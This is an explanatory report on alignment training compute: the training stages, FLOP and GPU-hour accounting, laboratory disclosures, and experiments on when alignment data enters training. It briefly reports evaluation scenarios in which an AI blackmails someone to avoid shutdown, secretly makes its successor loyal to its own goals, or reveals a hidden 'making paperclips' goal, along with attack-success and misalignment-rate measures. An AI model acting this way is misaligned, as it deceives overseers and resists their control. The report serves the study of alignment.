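# How Much Training Compute to Spend on Alignment, and at Which Stage

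## How language models are trained and where alignment data enters

A language model is a program that predicts text. Common chatbots and coding agents are language models that have gone through several stages of training. Each stage uses computation, and every developer has a limited amount of it. Developers can use some of it for alignment training, which is meant to make a model act on its developer's intended values and rules, including in cases that nobody demonstrated exactly. They have to decide how much alignment training to do and at which stage. Alignment compute is the computation used for this training, though a broader definition also includes data generation, experiments and evaluation.

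The decisions about how much compute to spend on alignment and at which stage to spend it depend on each other. A document about good AI behaviour can enter on the first day of training or near the end. Because the stages work differently, the timing may change both how much compute the document takes and how it affects the finished model.

### The stages of training

Text reaches a model as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts the next token in a document. The training program compares the prediction with the token that follows, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make that token more probable. Nobody labels the text as good or bad, so the model learns only from which token comes next. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of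 Artificial Intelligence, reports that a current open model, the largest in its family, has about 375 billion parameters and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but has no settled role as an assistant.

An alignment intervention at this stage changes the text, by filtering or rewriting it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) removed discussion of AI systems using a blocklist, which flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite web pages. One page offered a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with little around it except a comment form. The model turned the page into a conversation in which a parent explains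 to a child what the picture shows and why it is painful, which kept the historical fact in the training data and added some context. The group also converted the most harmful pages into dialogues where one speaker asks for something dangerous and the other declines and explains why.

Midtraining is a shorter stage that still trains the model to predict the next token, but on selected text, before the developer teaches it to act as an assistant. The largest K2-Horizon model was midtrained on about 1.9 trillion tokens, weighted towards long documents, reasoning, code and instruction following. The boundary with later stages is not sharp, since the K2 Team already included chat-format transcripts of agents at work. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) distinguishes midtraining, which keeps some general text in the mix, from continued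 pretraining, which it uses to mean a complete switch to specialised data.

The typical intervention here is to add alignment documents, which are synthetic texts in the style of pretraining data that describe or explain how an AI should behave. In one scenario from Tice and colleagues, an AI designing its own successor can either make it follow the developer's specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. For each such scenario, they generated thousands of documents, including news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction, in which an AI in a similar position takes the aligned option and the text explains why it avoided the other. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its model Claude should behave, along with stories about fictional AIs that follow it.

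Everything after midtraining is post-training. It commonly includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on transcripts of conversations or of agents using tools. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text now shows an assistant answering well, so the model learns to answer that way. Alignment data enters here as demonstrations, which are transcripts that show the desired behaviour. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million conversations, of which 150,000 concerned safety. In one dataset from Kutasov and colleagues, a user asks for advice on a hard problem, such as arbitrating a copyright dispute about AI-generated content. Claude drafts a reply, then rewrites it with the relevant part of the constitution in view, and the rewritten reply becomes the training example.

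Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. For example, if a user asks a coding assistant for a progress report after a test has failed, the preferred answer mentions the failure and the rejected answer leaves it out. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Unlike a demonstration, the pair includes an example of what to move away from. Another method first trains a separate preference model to score answers, then uses the scores as rewards. These scores can mislead in cases the preference model evaluates poorly. Kutasov and colleagues ran into this problem when they used a preference model to select examples of an AI agent facing an ethical dilemma, and they suspect that it was badly calibrated for such cases.

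In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies tasks and a way of scoring them, but no example answers. The model makes many attempts, a program or another model scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. K2-Horizon's tasks ran in settings such as a software sandbox, a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that a model with random parameters would almost never earn a reward, so reinforcement learning on language models starts from a pretrained one. An alignment intervention at this stage is an environment in which the reward depends on how the model behaves. Kutasov and colleagues describe environments built around a harmful request or an attempt to talk the model out of its rules. The original versions looked too much like plain chat,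 so they later added descriptions of software tools, though the model never needed the tools.

The order of the post-training stages varies. The open model in *Olmo 3* (2025) went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The K2 Team trained five specialist models with reinforcement learning, merged them into one and finished with supervised fine-tuning. "Late in training" can therefore refer to different stages at different laboratories, and a finding that a behaviour survives one sequence may not hold for the other.

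### Tokens, FLOP and GPU-hours

The standard measure of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication. For next-token training there is a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains. Running the model forward to get a prediction takes 2 operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds 4.

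Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. The formula gives 6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (550 × 10^9), or about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

Developers often count in GPU-hours instead, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. Dividing the FLOP by the rate the hardware sustains, which is well below its advertised peak, gives the GPU time. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which puts alignment data into pretraining from the start, trained a model of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10^21 FLOP for that run. At the reported rate of about 415 trillion FLOP per second per GPU, that comes to some 6,000 GPU-hours, close to the actual 6,300. Tice and colleagues put each of their runs at about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 processor. At the price of $2 an hour that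 *Olmo 3* uses, one of these runs would cost roughly $40,000.

For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, the formula should count only the active parameters. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 23.6 billion of these, which puts its pretraining at 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula leaves out the compute used to relate each token to the others in its context. According to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), this compute is small as long as the model's internal width exceeds a twelfth of the context length. The largest K2-Horizon model has a width of 6,144, which is well above that threshold in pretraining, where the context is 8,000 tokens. In the last midtraining stages, the context reaches 512,000 tokens and the width falls below the threshold, so the formula gives too low a figure.

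The formula fails more fundamentally for reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate its own training data. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts generation and updates separately. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes 2N FLOP and using one in an update takes 6N. The two token counts can differ because a developer may discard attempts that teach the model little, even though generating them took compute. Many methods also run a frozen copy of the model to measure how far training has changed it, which takes another 2N per token. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses the resulting total of 10N per token to calculate 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP for a small safety run with 3.09 billion parameters, 19,200 attempts and 14.3 million generated tokens. That is about one fifty-thousandth of the compute for the 6.9-billion-parameter run above, although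 it excludes the compute used by the model that judged the answers.

Even a corrected FLOP count understates how long reinforcement learning takes in practice. A model generates text one token at a time and has to read its parameters from memory for each one, so memory speed often limits how fast it generates, as *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) explains. A few very long attempts can also hold up all the others. In the main reinforcement learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), generation took 81% of a typical step's time for the smaller model and 87% for the larger.

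*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives enough detail on Olmo 3 to show how much a stage's share of compute can differ when measured in FLOP and in GPU-hours. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, reinforcement learning updates covered about 18.7 billion tokens. At 10N FLOP per token, that is 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.5% of what the standard formula gives for pretraining on 6 trillion tokens. The same stage took 95,900 GPU-hours, or 9% of the 1.05 million used for pretraining. Some of the gap may come from tokens that the model generated but the updates never used. Much of it arises because the processors that performed the updates were idle about 75% of the time. This stage trained the model for general reasoning, not alignment, but the arithmetic would be the same for alignment training, so a percentage "of compute" is hard to interpret without knowing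 the unit.

### The alignment prior, replay data and the alignment tax

A base model given the opening of a conversation between a user and an AI will write the AI's part, based on what its training text implied about how AIs behave. The alignment prior is the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model predicts for an AI before post-training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare the model to an author who can write many characters, and describe post-training as refining one of them, the assistant. They report a case in which pre-training text still seems to influence the model after post-training. When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model filled in "making paperclips", a stock goal in stories of AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded that goal.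 They are less sure how complete the author-and-character account is.

Post-training starts from the model's prior and may not reach every situation. Kutasov and colleagues hypothesise that where safety training has gaps, the model tends to fall back on this prior. If so, a developer can spend compute on improving the prior, closing the gaps, or both.

Training a model on new data can make it lose some of what it learned before. Replay data is ordinary training data mixed in with the new data to limit this forgetting. Liu and colleagues measure forgetting as the rise in prediction error on the original pretraining text, and their analysis traces it to the gradients of the old and new data. Each training step follows the gradient of the new data, the direction that reduces error on it fastest. Error on the old data also falls if its gradient points in a similar direction, but tends to rise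 if the two gradients conflict. Replay adds the old data's gradient to the step. It also takes more compute. In one variant, Tice and colleagues trained a finished base model on 500 million tokens of alignment documents together with 500 million tokens replayed from midtraining, which doubled the length of that stage. Whether the replayed tokens count as alignment compute depends on the definition.

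The alignment tax is the loss of general capability that alignment training causes. Researchers estimate it by comparing the scores of models trained with and without the alignment data on ordinary benchmarks. Tice and colleagues, who call it a safety tax, found a drop of 2 to 4 percentage points across seven benchmarks. They did not have the resources to repeat their pretraining runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop is due to chance. The tax does not include the compute used for alignment training, so an intervention that uses little compute could still cause a large loss of capability.

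### Refusing harmful requests and avoiding unintended goals

Studies of alignment training measure one of two things. The older and more common measure is refusal. A tester sends the model harmful requests, sometimes with text designed to defeat its training, and counts how often it complies. Maini and colleagues report this figure, called the attack success rate, as does *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). Because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly, Sam and colleagues also check how often their models refuse harmless requests.

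The other measure, the misalignment rate, is the share of test cases in which a model takes the misaligned action when nobody has asked for harm. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 questions, including the successor-design scenario, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* uses multiple-choice questions of the same kind. Kutasov and colleagues use more realistic tests. In one, an AI agent reads company email, learns that it is about to be shut down, and finds material it could use to blackmail the person responsible. Picking an option from a list is a much weaker test than acting with tools, so the rates are comparable only within one test.

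Maini and colleagues cut the rate at which models obeyed harmful instructions from 38.8% to 8.4%. Tice and colleagues reported a similar drop, from 45% to 9%, but they measured how often models made bad choices without being instructed to. The two measures are easy to confuse because the numbers are so close.

Some evidence suggests that training a model to refuse harmful requests does not also make it behave well on its own initiative. Anthropic's alignment data for Claude 4 consisted mostly of ordinary chat, with no examples of agents using tools. Kutasov and colleagues write that this had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but it did not stop the blackmail. Tice and colleagues saw the misalignment rate of their best model rise slightly after post-training, which they attribute to safety data that dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous or toxic material. That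 explanation is untested. Still, a developer who uses the alignment budget mostly for refusal training cannot assume that it will also improve what the model does unprompted.

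## What counts as alignment compute and what laboratories disclose

If a developer announces that 1% of its compute goes to alignment, the figure could describe very different amounts of work, depending on what the developer counts as alignment and what total it divides by.

### Numerators and denominators

A hypothetical developer used 1 million GPU-hours for the final training run that produced its released model. Of those hours, 5,000 went to alignment documents in midtraining and another 5,000 to alignment data in post-training. Before the run, the developer used 8,000 GPU-hours to generate and filter the data with an existing model, and 60,000 to try out different mixtures on smaller models. Testing how the models behaved took another 12,000. Over the same period, the developer used 10 million GPU-hours of research compute, which covers all research and development, including the final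 run. Serving customers took another 10 million.

| What the developer counts | GPU-hours | Relative to the final run | Relative to research compute | Relative to all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training only | 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Training and data generation | 18,000 | 1.8% | 0.18% | 0.09% |
| Training, data generation, experiments and evaluation | 90,000 | 9% | 0.9% | 0.45% |

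The largest percentage is 180 times the smallest, although they all describe the same model. The developer could say that its alignment effort was equivalent to 9% of the final run, and a critic could answer that it was 0.05% of the company's compute. Both would be right. (The 9% is a ratio and not strictly a share, since the experiments took place outside the final run.)

Someone planning a final run needs the 1% figure, because it is the share of the run that alignment data takes up, but deciding whether to start an alignment programme requires the wider count, because preparation took eight times as much compute as the training itself. The developer does not have to repeat all of that preparation for every model, though. If it used the same data and recipe for three models of this size, each model's share of the wider count would fall from 90,000 GPU-hours to about 37,000.

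Even the narrow count depends on whether it includes replay data. Suppose the developer adds ordinary text to midtraining only to limit forgetting, in the same amount as the alignment documents. Counting that text would raise the 1% to 1.5%. But if the developer had planned to train on it anyway, the alignment documents did not add that compute, and the figure should stay at 1%.

### Training that serves two purposes

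Training that makes a model both more useful and better aligned is harder to classify. For example, the better answer in a preference pair might admit that a test has failed. Training on that pair teaches the model to be honest, but it also makes the model more reliable for programmers, so a developer with no interest in alignment might still pay for it.

Learning from human feedback has had this dual purpose from the start. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described OpenAI's InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. The method combined human-written demonstrations with reinforcement learning against a preference model. The paper presented all of this as alignment, which it defined as making a model helpful, honest and harmless. But labellers put helpfulness to the user first when they ranked answers for training, and gave priority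 to truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations.

The InstructGPT paper gives compute figures for its largest model in petaflop/s-days (the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day). Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, which together are 1.8% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3, the base model. If all post-training counts as alignment, that is roughly InstructGPT's alignment compute, apart from training the preference model. The figure includes compute spent on ordinary pretraining text, which the researchers mixed into the reinforcement learning stage to reduce the alignment tax (the loss of performance on other tasks). If only training for honesty and harmlessness counts, the share must be lower, but the published figures are not detailed enough to calculate it.

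A developer could count none, all or part of such training. Suppose the invented run above also included 40,000 GPU-hours of preference training with mixed aims. Excluding it keeps the narrow count at 1% of the final run, and including it all gives 5%. If a quarter of the pairs mainly concerned honesty or harmful requests, and each pair took the same compute, counting only that quarter would give 2%. This compromise requires someone to decide what each pair is mainly about, and many pairs have no single main subject.

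Another approach is to count only the training that the developer would not have done without a concern for alignment. This would exclude much of its preference training, since a company cannot sell an assistant that ignores instructions. The approach is the best basis for setting a budget because it isolates the part that the developer can change. However, it is poorly suited to public reporting, since outsiders would have to take the developer's word about what it would have trained otherwise. Published reports would be more informative if they gave the figure both with and without the mixed training.

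### Rules for classifying and logging compute

In late 2026, several researchers proposed detailed rules for classifying a laboratory's compute. They wanted to slow AI development, which advocates call pacing, and a limit on capability research needs a definition of what it covers. Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition that could be used in legislation or voluntary commitments in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*

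Westover and Sheffield want a definition of capabilities activities that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to apply. Restricting the compute companies spend on these activities should substantially slow AI progress, even if companies adjust or redescribe their work to escape the label. The simplest definition that meets these criteria would treat everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one, partly so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety, and partly because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. They would exempt "narrow safety activities" and narrow product development, but they suggest dropping one or both exemptions if the rule proves too hard to apply.

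In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield argue, it is much more acceptable to count harmless work as capabilities work than to exempt work that speeds up AI progress. This makes sense for a limit that companies have reasons to evade, because the limit would stop working if a company could relabel a large capability experiment as safety research. A company whose safety project was wrongly counted could still carry it out by making room under the limit. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little computation as negligible, whatever their label.

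Neither rule suits an alignment budget. Preferring false positives produces a low estimate of safety work, which is useful as a cautious limit but doesn't show how much compute alignment uses. Ignoring low-compute work could exclude most alignment work. In the invented example, alignment training took 0.1% of research compute, which hardly affects the pace of AI progress but may greatly affect how the model behaves.

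Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a database of every workload on its processors, measured in GPU-hours. The entry for a research job would record its owner, processor type, time window, code and datasets. It would also link to the AI agent that started the job, if there was one, and to any further jobs that followed from it. The entry for internal use of a model by staff or agents would record the model, the number of tokens, and any research jobs launched as a result. Entries for monitoring jobs would link to the workloads they monitor.

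The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities, and the company would estimate how much of its hardware stood idle. Every two weeks, it might publish the totals, its method, an estimated error rate, and descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. A third-party auditor would check the disclosure.

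Dean and Larsen count as capabilities any compute with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They illustrate the result with an invented company:

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers, where the outputs feed back into training | 2% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
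| Non-capabilities research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

In this example, non-capabilities research is 4% of all compute but 5.9% of research and development compute. A company that wanted a larger number could also count the compute used for misuse classifiers and report that 8% of all compute goes to safety.

Under these categories, most alignment training would probably count as capabilities work. A final run trains a more capable model, so all of its GPU-hours would go under capabilities, including those spent on alignment documents. Dean and Larsen also list data generation and filtering under capabilities. For the invented developer from the start of this section, only the behavioural tests and some of the experiments might count as safety work.

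A developer could still get a better count from the underlying log. Each research entry points to its datasets, so the developer could tag the alignment datasets and multiply a job's GPU-hours by their share of the tokens. If midtraining took 50,000 GPU-hours and alignment documents made up a tenth of the tokens, 5,000 GPU-hours would count as alignment. For reinforcement learning, the developer would have to log the GPU-hours for generation and updates separately for each environment, because some tasks lead to much longer attempts than others.

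Logs are useful to outsiders only if they can trust them. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides verification into two tasks. Auditors must confirm that the compute they can see goes where the company claims, and they must rule out compute they cannot see. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown if companies try hard to get around it. With additional measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, the error could still be larger than all the non-capabilities research in their example. Such a system might verify a large cut in capability research without being able to show whether alignment spending had doubled.

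### Disclosures about safety research and monitoring

The most direct figure from a frontier laboratory (a company that builds the most capable models) comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026. Anthropic proposed tracking how laboratories allocate compute, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development.

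Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, says Anthropic considers the figure conservative because it excludes work that serves both capability and safety, and the separate compute used to run safety classifiers. The company also points out that safety research often needs less compute than training frontier models, so a share of compute does not measure the overall effort. For example, a team studying a model's internal workings might use far less compute per researcher than a pretraining team.

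The 6% figure covers safety research, which may have little to do with training the released model. Some of that research, such as experiments on how to train models to behave well, could be alignment compute in the wider sense, but work to understand or monitor models would not count even then. The figure would also leave out some training that makes Claude both more useful and better aligned, because Anthropic excludes work with both purposes. It is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on Anthropic's alignment compute.

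A single week is also a small sample. Suppose a laboratory uses 100 units of research compute a week, of which 40 go to a large training run and 6 to safety. If the run ends and nothing replaces it, the safety share rises from 6% to 10% without any more safety work. Anthropic calls its measurements prototypes, according to IT之家. Comparisons with other laboratories would need a common method and independent checks.

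News reports disagree about what an accompanying figure of 12% measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes it as AI-driven research's share of research and development compute, which would not measure safety work. The 12% is therefore not a reliable measure of safety spending.

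OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced a team to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured to date, over four years. This was a fraction of a fixed stock, and the wording left room for interpretation. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023. On one reading, the team would get 20 units in total, or 5 a year. If the company's compute later grew to 500 units a year, OpenAI could keep its promise while giving the team only 1% of its annual compute.

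The team does not seem to have received even that. Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Jeremy Kahn then reported in *Fortune* that the team's allocation had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI—but never delivered, sources say*, 2024). Kahn relied on anonymous sources, and OpenAI has not published an account of what the team used. The pledge shows what OpenAI was willing to promise in 2023, but it is not reliable evidence of how much compute alignment research received or needed.

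A more recent 20% figure from OpenAI refers to safety monitoring. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI paused some frontier training in August 2026 and that its new safety monitoring adds about a fifth to compute. If a workload of 100 units needs another 20 for monitoring, then monitoring takes a sixth of the combined total. Monitoring may catch a misaligned action, but it does not train the model to behave differently, so it is not alignment compute on either the narrow or the wider count, although it competes for the same processors. Economic models of safety spending define the category differently again. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, treats safety compute as research that builds up knowledge.

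### How final training runs compare with research compute

Relating a share of research compute to a share of a training run requires knowing how much of a laboratory's research compute goes into final runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate this for three companies. The research group Epoch AI, which published their analysis, had previously estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies, disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

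| Company | Spending period | Research and development compute | Share in final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. To allow for the delay between training and release, Denain and Wu compared each company's spending with the models it released in a period starting one quarter later. A final run here includes pretraining and post-training.

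The two Chinese companies disclosed their total spending but not what each run cost. Denain and Wu therefore estimated the FLOP for each released model and converted it to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a processor's peak speed that a run achieves. For pretraining, they mostly assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per processor-hour. On the processor they assumed, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.2 million at the highest utilisation and lowest price, and $5.6 million at the lowest utilisation and highest price. They estimated the uncertainty by sampling repeatedly from these ranges. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model called Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers the share to about 12%.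 That figure is too low, because the denominator still includes the research spending on Hailuo.

These are also shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments tend to use processors less efficiently than a final run, with more failed jobs and more time spent waiting. If a final run accounts for 10% of spending and runs at 30% utilisation, while everything else runs at 15%, the final run would perform 18% of the FLOP.

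Even so, the estimates show that a small share of research compute could be large relative to a final run. At a company where final runs take 10% of research compute, safety work that takes 6% would use 60% as much compute as all the final runs combined. The 6% is a share of research compute, so it doesn't mean that safety work took 6% of the compute used to train the model. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its ratio of research compute to final-run compute resembles OpenAI's in 2024.

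### What the published stage splits reveal

Some developers report the compute used in each stage of a final training run. These figures do not separate alignment from other training, but they can set an upper bound on alignment's share. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the context length and 5,000 for post-training. Post-training was about 0.2% of the total, and alignment training took no more than that unless DeepSeek also put alignment data into the earlier stages. The count excludes earlier research and experiments.

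DeepSeek's later models used much more post-training. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) reports 147,000 GPU-hours for training the reasoning model on top of V3's base: 101,000 for an experimental version trained without demonstrations, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself. The total is about 5% of V3's GPU-hours. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that post-training for the successor model cost more than 10% as much as pretraining.

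Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, falls in a similar range. Morrison and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning stage of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 9% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. The coding-tool company Cursor did proportionally more training on Composer 2, a coding agent built on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson of Cursor wrote in March 2026 that only about a quarter of the compute in the final model came from the base, and the rest from Cursor's own training. That training included more next-token prediction on code as well as reinforcement learning, so the remaining three-quarters is not all post-training.

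Most of the additional post-training compute in these reports went into reasoning, coding and tool use, so growth in post-training does not imply growth in alignment training. It can even reduce alignment's share of compute. If the invented developer added 2 million GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on code to its 1-million-hour run, the same 10,000 hours of alignment training would drop from 1% to 0.33% of the total. The model might then need more alignment training, because it would have had more opportunity to learn unwanted behaviour, but the percentage alone is not enough to tell.

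As of early December 2026, no frontier laboratory appears to have published the alignment share of a final training run. The available disclosures use other numerators, other denominators or both:

| Developer | Numerator | Denominator | Figure | Period or model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety work, without mixed-purpose work or classifiers | Research and development compute | about 6% | 13–20 July 2026 | IT之家; EconoTimes |
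| OpenAI | Superalignment research (pledge) | Compute secured by July 2023 | 20% | Four years from July 2023 | Leike and Sutskever |
| OpenAI | Safety monitoring | Compute before monitoring | about 20% extra | August 2026 | Constantin |
| OpenAI | Final training runs | Research and development compute spending | 9.6% | 2024 | Denain and Wu |
| MiniMax | Final training runs | Research and development compute spending | 22.6% | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | Denain and Wu |
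| Z.ai | Final training runs | Research and development compute spending | 12.3% | Second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | Denain and Wu |
| OpenAI | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Pretraining FLOP | 1.8% | InstructGPT, 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues |
| DeepSeek | Post-training | Final-run GPU-hours | 0.2% | V3, 2024 | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| DeepSeek | Post-training | Pretraining cost | over 10% | V3.2, 2025 | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
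| Allen Institute for AI | Reinforcement learning | Pretraining GPU-hours | 9% | Olmo 3 32B, 2025 | Morrison and colleagues |
| Cursor | Cursor's own training | All compute in the final model | about 75% | Composer 2, 2026 | Robinson |

Combining rows from different companies would not give a valid estimate for a typical laboratory. For instance, multiplying Anthropic's 6% by OpenAI's 9.6% would assume that safety work takes the same share of a final run as of everything else, and nothing in the disclosures supports that.

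### Estimating the safety share from open data

When training data is open, it is at least possible to count examples. Tice and colleagues, whose experiment added alignment data in pretraining and midtraining, used data from Olmo 3 for post-training. About 150,000 of the 2.15 million supervised fine-tuning conversations (7.0%) concerned safety, as did 26,000 of the 270,000 preference training pairs (9.6%).

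Neither percentage is a share of compute, because training compute depends on the number of tokens and examples vary in length. A refusal may take a few sentences, while a worked solution to a mathematics problem can run to thousands of words. Suppose the safety conversations averaged 400 tokens and the others 1,200. The safety data would then contain 60 million of 2.46 billion tokens and account for 2.4% of fine-tuning compute. If the lengths were reversed, the same 7% of examples would account for 18%.

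The two percentages also cannot be averaged into one figure for post-training, because a preference pair takes more compute than a single conversation of similar length. Each pair contains two answers, and DPO, like many reinforcement learning methods, usually also runs a frozen copy of the model. A correct total has to weight each stage by the compute it uses.

The safety data in fine-tuning accounts for a tiny share of the whole run's compute under any of these assumptions. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, one pass over 60 million tokens takes about 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP. The longer version, with 180 million tokens, takes 7.5 × 10^18. Pretraining and midtraining took about 2.3 × 10^22, so the safety conversations add between 0.01% and 0.03%. Doubling this part of alignment training would barely change the compute used in the final run, although writing and testing another 150,000 good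 conversations might be expensive.

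## Choosing when alignment data enters the training run

Alignment data takes up so little of a final training run's compute that a developer could add it at almost any stage. The choice of stage therefore depends mainly on how timing affects the finished model.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) is an early comparison of when to introduce human preferences in training. Korbak and colleagues trained models with about 100 million parameters on roughly 3.3 billion tokens. Some models used human preferences from the start, while others began with standard pretraining and switched to preference-based fine-tuning for the last 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens. According to Sam and colleagues, using preferences in pretraining produced lower toxicity scores than fine-tuning did. Maini and colleagues changed their data from the first token and did not vary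 the starting point.

Later tests of SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released, gave mixed results. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, SafeLM complied with fewer harmful requests than the study's own models of the same size, but it refused 33.2% of harmless requests, compared with at most 17.2% for the others. After Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SafeLM on harmful examples in *Beyond Safe Data*, it complied with more than 75% of harmful requests. Starting alignment training early does not by itself make a model robust, but neither test shows whether the same data would have worked better or worse later in training. The 2026 experiments below address that question more directly.

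### How entry points compare before and after post-training

Tice and colleagues compared three points at which to introduce alignment documents when training 6.9-billion-parameter models. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens and midtraining used 50 billion. One model trained on alignment documents throughout both stages, at about 1% of the text. Another trained on them only in midtraining, also at about 1%. A third finished midtraining without them and then trained on 1 billion more tokens, half of them from alignment documents. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

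Tice and colleagues describe the continuation as the final 1% of base-model training, but one billion of 551 billion tokens is about 0.2%, so the documents entered even later than they describe.

| Entry point | Tokens of alignment documents | Misalignment rate, base model | Misalignment rate, after post-training | Same, on held-out questions | Average capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
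| None | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 29.2% | 49% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.6% | 45% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 21.6% | 47% |
| Continuation | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 12.6% | 47% |

The main misalignment rates come from 2,671 questions whose scenarios also appear in the alignment documents. The held-out rates come from 1,503 questions with no matching documents. The models rank in the same order on both sets, so memorised scenarios alone don't explain the differences between them.

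In the base models, adding the documents later reduced misalignment more. The continuation cut the misalignment rate to below 1% with a fraction of the documents, compared with 9% when documents were included throughout training. This is probably because the continuation model trained on almost no other text afterwards that could dilute their influence.

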